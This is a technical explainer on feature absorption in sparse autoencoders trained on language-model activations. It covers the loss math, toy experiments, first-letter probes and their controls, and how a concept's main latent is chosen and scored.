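# Measuring whether a sparse autoencoder represents a concept: probe-based and token-level metrics for absorption

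## What a sparse autoencoder is and why a concept can go missing from its latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that people can understand. Each part is a direction in the larger model's activation space, and ideally it represents one human concept, such as a language, a topic or the first letter of a word. But the directions come without labels, and training doesn't guarantee that a particular concept gets its own direction. Researchers have built tests to check whether it does. Much of this work concerns feature absorption, in which a direction that seems to represent a concept doesn't activate on some of the words it should cover.

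### From text to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token often includes the space before the word, usually written as an underscore, so `_short` is the word "short" as it appears in the middle of a sentence. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, and every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation, a vector $a$.

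Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If "starts with S" has a direction, the activation at `_snake` has some component along it and the activation at `_dog` has little or none. Models also seem to represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one reason single neurons are hard to interpret. An SAE is an attempt to recover the separate directions, on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at any one token.

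It works in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are the latents. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), and the more the activation points along it, the more strongly the latent fires. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so that most latents are zero on most tokens. The second line is the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how strongly their latents fire. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The sum $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction, and the difference $a - \hat{a}$ is the error term.

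A latent's encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ, so under absorption a latent can fail to fire on some inputs that contain the concept its decoder direction represents.

The width of an SAE is its number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, so a low L0 means high sparsity. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes one with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59.

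In the classic design, training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Newer designs impose sparsity in other ways. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every latent below a threshold and penalises the number that remain active. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of $k$ per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

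Neither term of the loss refers to concepts. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) treats all these designs as versions of one optimisation problem and shows that this problem has solutions with zero reconstruction error that recover none of the true concept directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents represent the concepts they seem to represent.

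### "Starts with S" and "short"

Concepts often come in hierarchies. One concept is the parent of another, its child, if it is present whenever the child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short" because the word "short" always starts with S, though many other words do too.

A sparse autoencoder could encode `_short` cleanly with two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But it can produce the same reconstruction with one active latent if the decoder direction of the "short" latent includes some of the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent does not activate on this word.

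Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this arrangement in the Gemma Scope SAE just described, which reads layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector, and in a test prompt full of S words it fired on all of them except `_short`. On that token, latent 1085 fired instead. It is a token-aligned latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction (1 would mean identical directions), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

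Anyone who labelled latent 6510 from the inputs that activate it most strongly would write "starts with S" and miss the exception. The exception is easy to catch in this case because anyone can check which words start with S. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a companion post from the same group, argues that the conditions for absorption are almost everywhere, because any statement of the form "X is Y", such as "dogs are animals" or "3 is a number", implies that two concepts occur together. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses where a latent must track every instance of a behaviour such as deception, for which nobody has a reliable list of positive cases to check the latent against.

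### Why training favours the gap

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues calculate the saving exactly for a small case. Let the orthogonal unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions of the parent and child concepts. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The child appears only with its parent, so both are present with probability $p_{11}$, the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, and neither otherwise.

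Two latents without offsets encode these inputs. A number $d$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- Latent 1, for the parent, has encoder direction $f_1 - d f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$.
- Latent 2, for the child, has encoder direction $f_2$ and decoder direction $f_2 + d f_1$.

At $d = 0$, each latent detects and reconstructs only its own concept. As $d$ grows, the child concept suppresses the parent's latent more strongly, and the child's latent adds more of the parent's direction to the reconstruction.

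Take the input $f_1 + f_2$, which plays the part of `_short`. Latent 1 fires at $(f_1 - d f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - d$, and latent 2 fires at 1. The decoder adds up

$$(1-d)\,f_1 + (f_2 + d f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

and $d$ cancels. When the parent is present alone, latent 1 fires at 1, latent 2 stays at 0, and the output is $f_1$. When neither is present, nothing fires. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $d$, and the first term of the loss cannot tell these solutions apart.

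The second term can. Total firing is $2 - d$ when both concepts are present and 1 when only the parent is, so the expected sparsity cost is

$$p_{11}(2-d) + p_{10}.$$

Suppose the parent is present on a quarter of all inputs and the child on a twentieth, which gives $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$.

| Degree of absorption $d$ | Parent's latent on "short" | Child's latent on "short" | Reconstruction | Sparsity cost |
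|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | exact | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | exact | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | exact | 0.250 |

Full absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by a sixth without reducing reconstruction accuracy. The penalty falls linearly as $d$ increases, at a rate of $p_{11}$, so within this family of solutions training favors $d = 1$ whenever the child occurs with nonzero probability.

Part of this reduction is an artefact of latent 2's decoder direction growing from length 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ as $d$ rises, because a longer direction contributes more to the reconstruction per unit of firing. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. At full absorption, latent 2 then has to fire at about 1.41 rather than 1, and the sparsity penalty is $0.05 \times 1.41 + 0.20 \approx 0.271$. This is a smaller reduction, but the penalty is still below 0.30.

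*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists this loophole among the proof's limits, along with the missing offsets and the comparison of solutions only within a single family. The proof shows that absorbing beats not absorbing along one path, but leaves open whether the best possible SAE absorbs.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) keeps the L1 penalty, fixes the decoder directions at length one, and makes no assumption about how the data arise. He shows that if a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent fires, the pair can never be optimal unless their directions are identical. If we lower the dog latent slightly, in proportion to how strongly the labrador latent fires, and add the missing part of the dog direction to labrador's decoder direction, the reconstruction stays the same but total firing goes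 down. The dog latent never has to go below zero, because it is always on when the labrador latent is. Since this improvement is always available, a strict parent and its child cannot both survive training as separate, fully firing latents. Latents that take turns firing can survive, and absorption produces such a set, with one latent for "labrador" and another for "dog, but not labrador".

Dorrell also checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, he found no violations of his condition among about 14 million pairs of latents, but he did find some on French, German and computer code. His result applies to an idealized SAE whose latents can take any non-negative values, whereas a real encoder has to compute them from the activation in one pass. For the broader family that includes TopK and JumpReLU designs, Tang and colleagues prove the weaker result that hierarchical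 concepts create absorbing solutions where training can get stuck, because no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves them.

The word "absorption" also has a second, nearly opposite use in this literature. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it for an SAE that replaces several child latents with a single parent latent, such as one "fruit" direction in place of "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, each child is the parent's direction plus a private part of size $\alpha$, and each active latent adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to the loss. Coding $k$ active children separately gives a loss of $\lambda k$, while a single parent latent gives $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent therefore has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, but the detail about the children is lost. In the case of `_short`, the child's latent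 works and the parent's latent fails to fire where it should. *HiPACE* distinguishes the two senses, and the standard absorption metrics measure the kind found at `_short`.

### The toy experiment

A proof about chosen weights doesn't show whether training finds them, so Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations. They built the activations from four known concepts whose directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Concept 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They then trained an SAE with exactly four latents on 100 million of these activations, using the L1 penalty.

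When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each. The researchers then changed only the co-occurrence, so that concept 1 appeared only with concept 0, still on 5% of inputs overall. This reproduces the probabilities in the table above. The latent for concept 0 stopped firing when concept 1 was also present. In the sample values from the companion post, it fired at 0.99 when concept 0 was present alone and at 0 when both were present, while the latent for concept 1 fired at 1.42, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2}$ that a decoder direction of length one would require. The two independent concepts kept their clean latents.

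The effect also occurs when the concepts' directions are not orthogonal. In the same post's experiment with ten concepts in nine dimensions, where the directions had to overlap, the parent's latent again failed to fire when a child concept was present. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in another team's toy model, where a standard SAE's parent latent did not fire whenever its children did.

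### Partial absorption

Real concepts vary in strength. When the strength of concept 0 varied slightly (standard deviation 0.1), the parent's latent no longer always switched off when the child was present. It fired at 1.14 when the parent was present alone. With the child also present, it fired at 0.20 for a parent of strength 1.0, at 0.10 for strength 0.9, and not at all for strength 0.75. The child's latent fired at 1.37 in all three cases.

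According to the post, an absorbing latent adds the parent and child directions in one fixed ratio, so it can't add more of the parent when the parent is strong. The parent's own latent makes up the difference by firing weakly, which still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than firing in full. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It is awkward to measure because a test that checks only whether the parent's latent is on would count an activation of 0.10 as a success.

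Absorption does not need a strict hierarchy. In another run, concept 0 was present in 95% of the occurrences of concept 1. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the latent for concept 0, the parent, activated at 0.61 instead of 1.00 when both concepts were present. With a coefficient of 0.02, it did not activate in those cases. The extent of absorption therefore depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

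As well as hiding a concept from a latent, absorption can make a concept appear in the reconstruction when it is absent from the input. In the run at 0.02, the child's latent fired at 1.40 when both concepts were present and at 0.70 when only the child was present. These values suggest that the latent's decoder direction is an even mix of the two concepts. If so, the reconstruction of the child alone contains about half a unit of the parent.

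Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained one such SAE, a BatchTopK, on twelve concepts. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 concepts on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input, and it showed clear absorption. If one latent can cover both parent and child, the SAE can use the other for something else and reconstruct the input more accurately.

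Forcing the encoder and decoder to share the same directions prevents a latent from reading one thing and writing another, and it eliminated absorption in the companion post's toy models. However, *Broken Latents*, the group's next post, reports that SAEs with shared weights still seemed to show absorption, or something like it, when trained on Gemma 2 2B. The fix also failed in toy models with fewer latents than concepts. That shortage causes a separate problem called feature hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated concepts.

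### Four questions about each token

A silent latent is therefore ambiguous. Latent 6510 might be silent on a word because of absorption, but it might also be silent because Gemma never represented that word's first letter, or because the SAE failed to reconstruct it. Telling these apart takes four questions:

1. Is the concept in the model's own activation?
2. Is it still there in the SAE's reconstruction?
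3. Does the latent dedicated to the concept fire?
4. If that latent is silent, what carries the concept instead?

For `_short`, the answers are yes, yes, no, and latent 1085. If the first answer were no, the SAE would not be at fault, because it cannot recover a concept the model does not represent. If the first answer were yes and the second no, the concept would be in the error term, which is a loss but not absorption. Partial absorption complicates the third question, because how strongly the latent fires matters as well as whether it fires.

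Measuring at the token level means asking these questions about each vocabulary item separately, such as `_short`, `_snake` and `_sun`, instead of averaging over everything that starts with S. Absorption tends to make a latent miss particular words while it still fires on others that start with the same letter. An average can show what fraction of cases the latent misses, but token-level results are needed to identify the missed words and the latents that have absorbed them.

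## Training a reference probe and testing the reconstruction with it

To test whether a concept is present in the model's activation and remains in the reconstruction, researchers need a detector that doesn't depend on the SAE. They use a reference probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's own activations. The probe's weights also give a direction for the concept, which researchers can compare with every latent. An error in the probe therefore affects everything they measure with it.

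### Why first letters became the standard test

To count how often a latent fails to fire when it should, we need a complete list of the cases on which it should fire, and we rarely have one for natural language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* by studying models trained on chess and Othello games. These models read only lists of moves, but the rules determine what is on every square after each move, so a program can label a property such as "there is a knight on F3" without error.

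First-letter concepts offer the same advantage in an ordinary language model, because a vocabulary item's spelling determines its label. Each also has many child concepts, so absorption has many chances to occur.

The model has to learn spelling because it receives a token such as `_short` as a single unit, without the letters inside it. Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B's spelling by giving it ten solved examples and then a new token. It named first letters accurately for tokens of every length, but it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they grew longer. In a test based on full spellings, errors would therefore often count against an SAE for missing information that the model had not learned.

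However, first letters are a narrow sample of what a model represents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* suite of eight tests for SAEs includes one for absorption, acknowledge that tests of this kind cover only the few concepts with reliable labels. A first letter is also a fixed property of the token, unlike a concept such as deception, which depends on context.

### From the vocabulary to a probe

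Chanin and colleagues build the dataset and the probes as follows:

1. Keep the vocabulary items that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space.
2. Put each one in a prompt that asks for its first letter. The prompt starts with solved examples, such as `tartan has the first letter: T`, and ends with an unsolved one, such as `dog has the first letter:`, which the model should complete with `_D`.
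3. Record the residual stream at the chosen layer at the word's own token, here `_dog`.
4. Put 80% of the tokens in a training set and 20% in a test set, and report results only on the test set.
5. Train one logistic regression probe for each of the 26 letters.

The model reads from left to right, so the activation at `_dog` can reflect the solved examples before it but not the words after it.

For the letter S, the probe estimates

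$$P(\text{S}\mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a + c)}}$$

where the weight vector $w$ and the constant $c$ are what training adjusts. The probe answers "yes" when $w\cdot a + c$ is above zero. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the unit vector $p = w/\lVert w\rVert$, the probe direction. The number $a\cdot p$ is the activation's projection on that direction, and the probe answers "yes" when this projection exceeds the threshold $-c/\lVert w\rVert$.

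Accuracy is a poor score for such a probe. If 2% of tokens start with a given letter, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore use F1, which is zero for that probe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a "yes").

### What can go wrong with the probe

A probe for a rare letter has few positive examples to train and test on. If 40 tokens start with a letter, the split puts 32 in the training set and eight in the test set, so one miss lowers the measured recall by 12.5 percentage points. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the probe has 72 weights for every positive training example, more than enough to fit incidental features of those particular tokens. An average over 26 letters hides this problem because it counts the rarest letter as much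 as the most common one.

A probe can also succeed by recognising words and remembering their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed detecting this with a control task that gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. No language model could represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task "selectivity".

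They tried this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have got almost all of its score on the real tags by memorising. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one memorised a great deal.

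The control needs some adaptation for first letters. Each vocabulary item in the first-letter dataset appears only once, in either the training set or the test set. If each item were given a random letter independently, the probe would score at chance on the test set however much it memorised, because it can only reproduce the random labels of words in its training data. It can, however, exploit spelling variants, since `_short` may be in the training set and `SHORT` in the test set. A useful control would therefore give all variants of a word the same random letter, and a stricter split would keep them all in the same set.

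In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran a random-label control for probes trained on the latents of an SAE for Llama 3 8B. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.88 on real parts of speech and 0.54 on random ones. Memorizing individual words could therefore account for a good part of the score, but a gap of 34 percentage points remains.

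*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy, but the measure has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random label makes the control task trivial and unlike natural language, where the same word can take different labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so it also depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the activations. This fits Hewitt and Liang's own results, in which real-task accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against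 26.0). Comparing the selectivity of first-letter probes across layers could mislead in the same way.

Even a probe that generalises well may point in a direction that the model doesn't use. Logistic regression looks for the weights that best separate the classes, and these depend on the background variation as well as on the concept. Suppose that S words differ from other words by one unit along axis 1 and not at all along axis 2, and that the background noise on the two axes has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. For normally distributed noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights are

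$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_S - \mu_{other}) \propto (1,\,-0.8)$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the class averages. The classifier uses axis 2 to cancel noise on axis 1. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.78 with axis 1, where the concept actually lies. A latent that represents axis 2, which has nothing to do with S, has a cosine of −0.62 with the probe and would seem to carry evidence against S.

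One check is to compare the probe direction with the difference between the class averages, which is axis 1 in this example. Intervening on the model is a stronger check. Chanin and colleagues found that silencing latent 1085 on `_short` had a large effect on the model's preference for S, but the effect disappeared when they silenced only the part of the latent outside the probe direction. The model therefore seems to use what the probe measures for that token.

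Finally, the model may be too weak to represent the concept. In *SAEBench*, the tests that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns on the small Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues attributed to weaker representations of things like spelling. A good probe score doesn't rule this out, because even an untrained network passes along a lot of information about its input, which a probe can learn to use. On the suite's text-classification tasks, probes reached 94% accuracy on the activations of a trained Pythia-1B and 84% on those of the same network with random weights. To check for this, researchers can run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model, and they can ask the trained model to name the letter, as Chanin and colleagues did.

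Neither Chanin and colleagues nor *SAEBench* states a minimum F1 for the probe. Both metrics score only the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, which is fair to the SAE but makes a bad probe easy to overlook. A probe with a recall of 0.5 on 40 test words leaves 20 words to score, probably the ones on which the concept is most obvious, and the resulting absorption rate looks as precise as any other. Setting a minimum in advance, such as an F1 of 0.9 for each letter, would exclude such probes. The exact figure is a judgement call, but anyone who publishes absorption scores can at least report the F1 and the number of test words for each letter.

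### Splitting the projection into parts

Because the decoder works by addition, the projection on the probe direction splits exactly into contributions. Write $d_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $e = a - \hat{a}$ for the error term. The activation is then

$$a = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{dec} + e$$

and taking the dot product of both sides with $p$ gives

$$a\cdot p = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot p) + b_{dec}\cdot p + e\cdot p.$$

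Each latent contributes its firing strength times $d_i\cdot p$, which is the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe when decoder directions have length one. The decoder bias and the error term contribute the rest.

The table gives a worked example for two S words. The cosines are close to those of latents 6510 and 1085 in Gemma Scope, and the other numbers are invented.

| Contribution to the projection | `_snake` | `_short` |
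|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent (cosine 0.60) | 15 × 0.60 = 9.0 | 0 × 0.60 = 0 |
| "Short" latent (cosine 0.12) | 0 × 0.12 = 0 | 75 × 0.12 = 9.0 |
| All other latents | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Decoder bias | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Reconstruction** | **10.4** | **9.4** |
| Error term | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| **Activation** | **11.0** | **10.5** |

The totals are nearly the same for the two words, but they come from different latents. Both standard absorption metrics use the probe direction to identify latents like the "short" one, and the projection absorption score is a ratio of the contributions in this table.

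Percentages of the total can mislead because the total includes the decoder bias, which adds the same amount on every token and so can't help tell S words from others. The zero point is also arbitrary. If words that don't start with S have an average projection of 3, then only 7.5 of the 10.5 units on `_short` distinguish it from them. The identity is plain algebra, so it holds exactly for any vector $p$, including a random vector or a bad probe direction.

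### Applying the probe to the reconstruction

Researchers can test whether the SAE's output preserves the concept by applying the same probe to $\hat{a}$, with the probe's weights and threshold unchanged. Suppose the threshold in the example is 5. Both words' projections exceed it in the activation and in the reconstruction. If the error term on `_short` were 8.0 instead of 1.1, the reconstruction's projection would be only 2.5, and the probe would detect S in the activation but not in the reconstruction.

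It helps to compare the projections as well as the F1 scores. An SAE that reduced every S word's projection from 11 to 6 would keep perfect recall while losing almost half of the signal. Such shrinkage occurs because the L1 penalty makes latents fire more weakly than the best reconstruction requires. A small drop in all projections can also ruin recall if many S words lie just above the threshold, even though S words still rank above the rest.

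Retraining the probe on reconstructions tests whether any linear classifier could still find the concept in the SAE's output. Because retraining can change the probe's direction and threshold, uniform shrinkage doesn't affect the result, and the new probe can succeed even where the original direction is gone. For example, if the SAE kept the identity of each word but lost its first letter, a retrained probe could still learn which word directions go with S, and variants of the same words in the test set would raise its score. A retrained probe therefore needs its own random-label control. The contributions in the table above also refer to the original direction and would have to be recomputed for the new one.

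Some researchers train the probe on the latents themselves. This probe can give each latent any weight, whereas a linear probe on the reconstruction has to weight each one by $w\cdot d_i$. Even with this freedom, Bondielli and colleagues' probes scored 0.88 on latents, against 0.92 on the raw activations from the same layer. A probe on the model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence, also scored 0.88.

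In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team retrained probes on reconstructions to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and also tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) absent from the training data. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the other datasets.

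| Loss from probing the reconstruction instead | Familiar test data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same SAE, finetuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seems to have lost almost nothing on familiar data, but the loss is more than 15 times as large on the new prompts. The concept here is much vaguer than a first letter, so the sizes may not carry over. Still, the pattern suggests a weakness in the first-letter test, whose training and test words come from the same vocabulary and appear in the same prompt. Testing on a different prompt, or on capitalised words after training on lower-case ones, would be more demanding.

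The team also reported that probes restricted to a few latents did worse than ordinary probes on new data. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the post with the team, objected that this might happen even with a perfect SAE, because a classifier built from a few clean concepts won't necessarily generalise better. His objection doesn't apply to the results in the table, where the probe had access to the full reconstruction and still did worse.

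An older test used no probe. For their chess and Othello models, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues looked for latents that indicate a property of the board with a precision of at least 0.95 across 1,000 games. They then predicted that property in 1,000 other games whenever any of those latents fired, and called the F1 of the predicted boards "board reconstruction". The best chess SAEs scored 0.85, below linear probes on the model's activations.

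A score of 0.85 should be compared with a baseline. Shi and colleagues point out that the same method scored 0.52 at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board. The 0.52 score includes pieces on their starting squares, which a latent can get right without representing the current position. Excluding those squares can control for this, but Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

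### Why explained variance cannot replace the probe

Papers on SAEs usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\bar{a}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. It needs no labels, so it would be convenient if a high value guaranteed that a concept had survived.

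*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how far this score can mislead. In many language models, a few dimensions take on enormous values at a few tokens. These massive activations put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 accurately will score very well, however poorly it reconstructs the other directions.

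Let $s$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $U$ be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Then

$$U_{total} = s\,U_{PC1} + (1-s)\,U_{rest}.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{rest}$ is about $U_{total}/(1-s)$. For Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's SAEs did not explain 33.0% of that part, but this is less than 0.04% of the total variance, so their explained variance was 99.96%. The reported error understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

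These SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per activation dimension and five million training tokens, and published SAEs often avoid the problem. For several public collections, Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained fraction outside PC1 by the total unexplained fraction. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, the collection behind most of the absorption results, but 2.1 for its successor, Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. The results depend heavily on which tokens are included. When they removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme size, Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03. Dropping the first token of each text reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

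Explained variance would be a poor substitute for the probe test even without massive activations, because it averages over every direction. If the probe direction for S holds 0.1% of the variance, an SAE can lose it completely while its explained variance falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B explained between 74% and 89% of the variance, and the remaining 11% to 26% could include many concepts.

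Better reconstruction does not always improve concept detection. Delisle and Tan trained a second set of SAEs with the first principal component (PC1) removed from the input and added back at the end, which cut the error outside PC1 by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and by smaller amounts for other models. They then trained probes on 20 latents from each kind of SAE to classify sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

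### A concept without a latent of its own

A probe on the reconstruction measures only the sum of the latents' contributions. Its output would be the same whether the 9.0 units on `_short` came from a "starts with S" latent, from a "short" latent, or from ten latents that each fire at 9 and have a cosine of 0.1 with the probe direction.

For chess models, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues measured both board reconstruction and coverage, which is the average F1 score of the single latent that best matches each board property. The best SAEs reached 0.85 on board reconstruction but only 0.48 on coverage, so groups of latents held a good deal of information about the board that no single latent matched.

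Bondielli and colleagues found something similar for parts of speech. 498 latents were enough to classify words into 17 categories almost as well as the full SAE, but no category had its own latent. They also point out that a category with few word forms, such as determiners, doesn't need its own latent, because a latent for each form will cover it. The same could be true of first letters. An SAE with a separate latent for every S word, each with a small part of the S direction in its decoder, would pass the reconstruction test on all of those words without having a "starts with S" latent.

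## Finding the dedicated latent and scoring when it fires

To find out whether an SAE has a latent for "starts with S", researchers have to search thousands of unlabelled latents. They pick the one that fits the concept best, called the main latent, and score it as a classifier, counting each word it fires on as a "yes". The score depends on the SAE, but also on how they chose the latent and how strongly it must fire to count.

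### Choosing the main latent

Chanin and colleagues choose the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the reference probe's direction. For each letter, one or two latents aligned with the probe far better than the rest.

Another method uses a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses only $k$ latents. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied sparse probing to the neurons of seven language models, looking for over 100 properties of text. To choose the $k$ latents, Chanin and colleagues first train a logistic regression probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on just those. With $k = 1$, the main latent is the one with the largest positive weight.

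The cheapest method is to compare each latent's average activation on examples with and without the concept:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\text{with}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\text{with}}$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over the examples that contain the concept, and $\bar{z}_i^{\text{without}}$ is its average over the rest. The main latent is the one with the largest difference between these averages. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues use this method in a separate test with 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession. They chose it because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it performs about as well as more complex methods.

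On the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 0 to 9, the cosine method and the k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ gave nearly identical F1 scores. Chanin and colleagues concluded that when one latent is obviously aligned with the probe, any reasonable method would probably find it, and they chose cosine similarity because it takes less computation. However, they compared F1 scores averaged over letters, so the two methods could have picked different latents for a few letters.

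The methods can pick different latents when latents differ in how strongly they fire. Suppose latent A fires at 15 on 80% of S words and never on other words, so its mean difference is 12. Latent B averages 100 on S words and 85 on other words, so its mean difference is 15. The mean-difference method picks latent B, although it fires on every word. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a real latent that fires very often, on about 20% of tokens, and has no clear meaning.

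The L1-penalised probe also favours strong latents. A latent that fires ten times as strongly needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, so it incurs a tenth of the penalty. Rescaling all latents to the same spread removes this advantage. Cosine similarity, by contrast, ignores a latent's strength, offset and threshold. A latent can therefore point almost exactly along the probe direction but rarely fire because its offset is too negative.

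For an absorption test, the main latent should also be more active when the concept is present. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ranked latents by the absolute size of the mean difference, so a latent for the opposite concept could also rank highly. When the task was to tell whether a historical figure was male, the best single latent was one that an automatic description linked to references to women. That latent classifies well once a probe gives it a negative weight, but it would be wrong to call it a "male" latent.

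Researchers can check their choice of latent by intervening on the model. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, this often moved Gemma 2 2B's answer a long way towards the new letter, so the model seems to use these latents' outputs. But results varied a lot around the average, with some words edited completely and others unaffected.

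### Turning activations into a score

Let TP be the number of S words on which the main latent fires, FP the number of other words on which it fires, and FN the number of S words on which it is silent. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Absorption mainly lowers recall, while precision can stay high. Chanin and colleagues report F1 because many SAEs had extreme precision or recall values. The sparsest SAEs had high precision and low recall, and the least sparse had the reverse.

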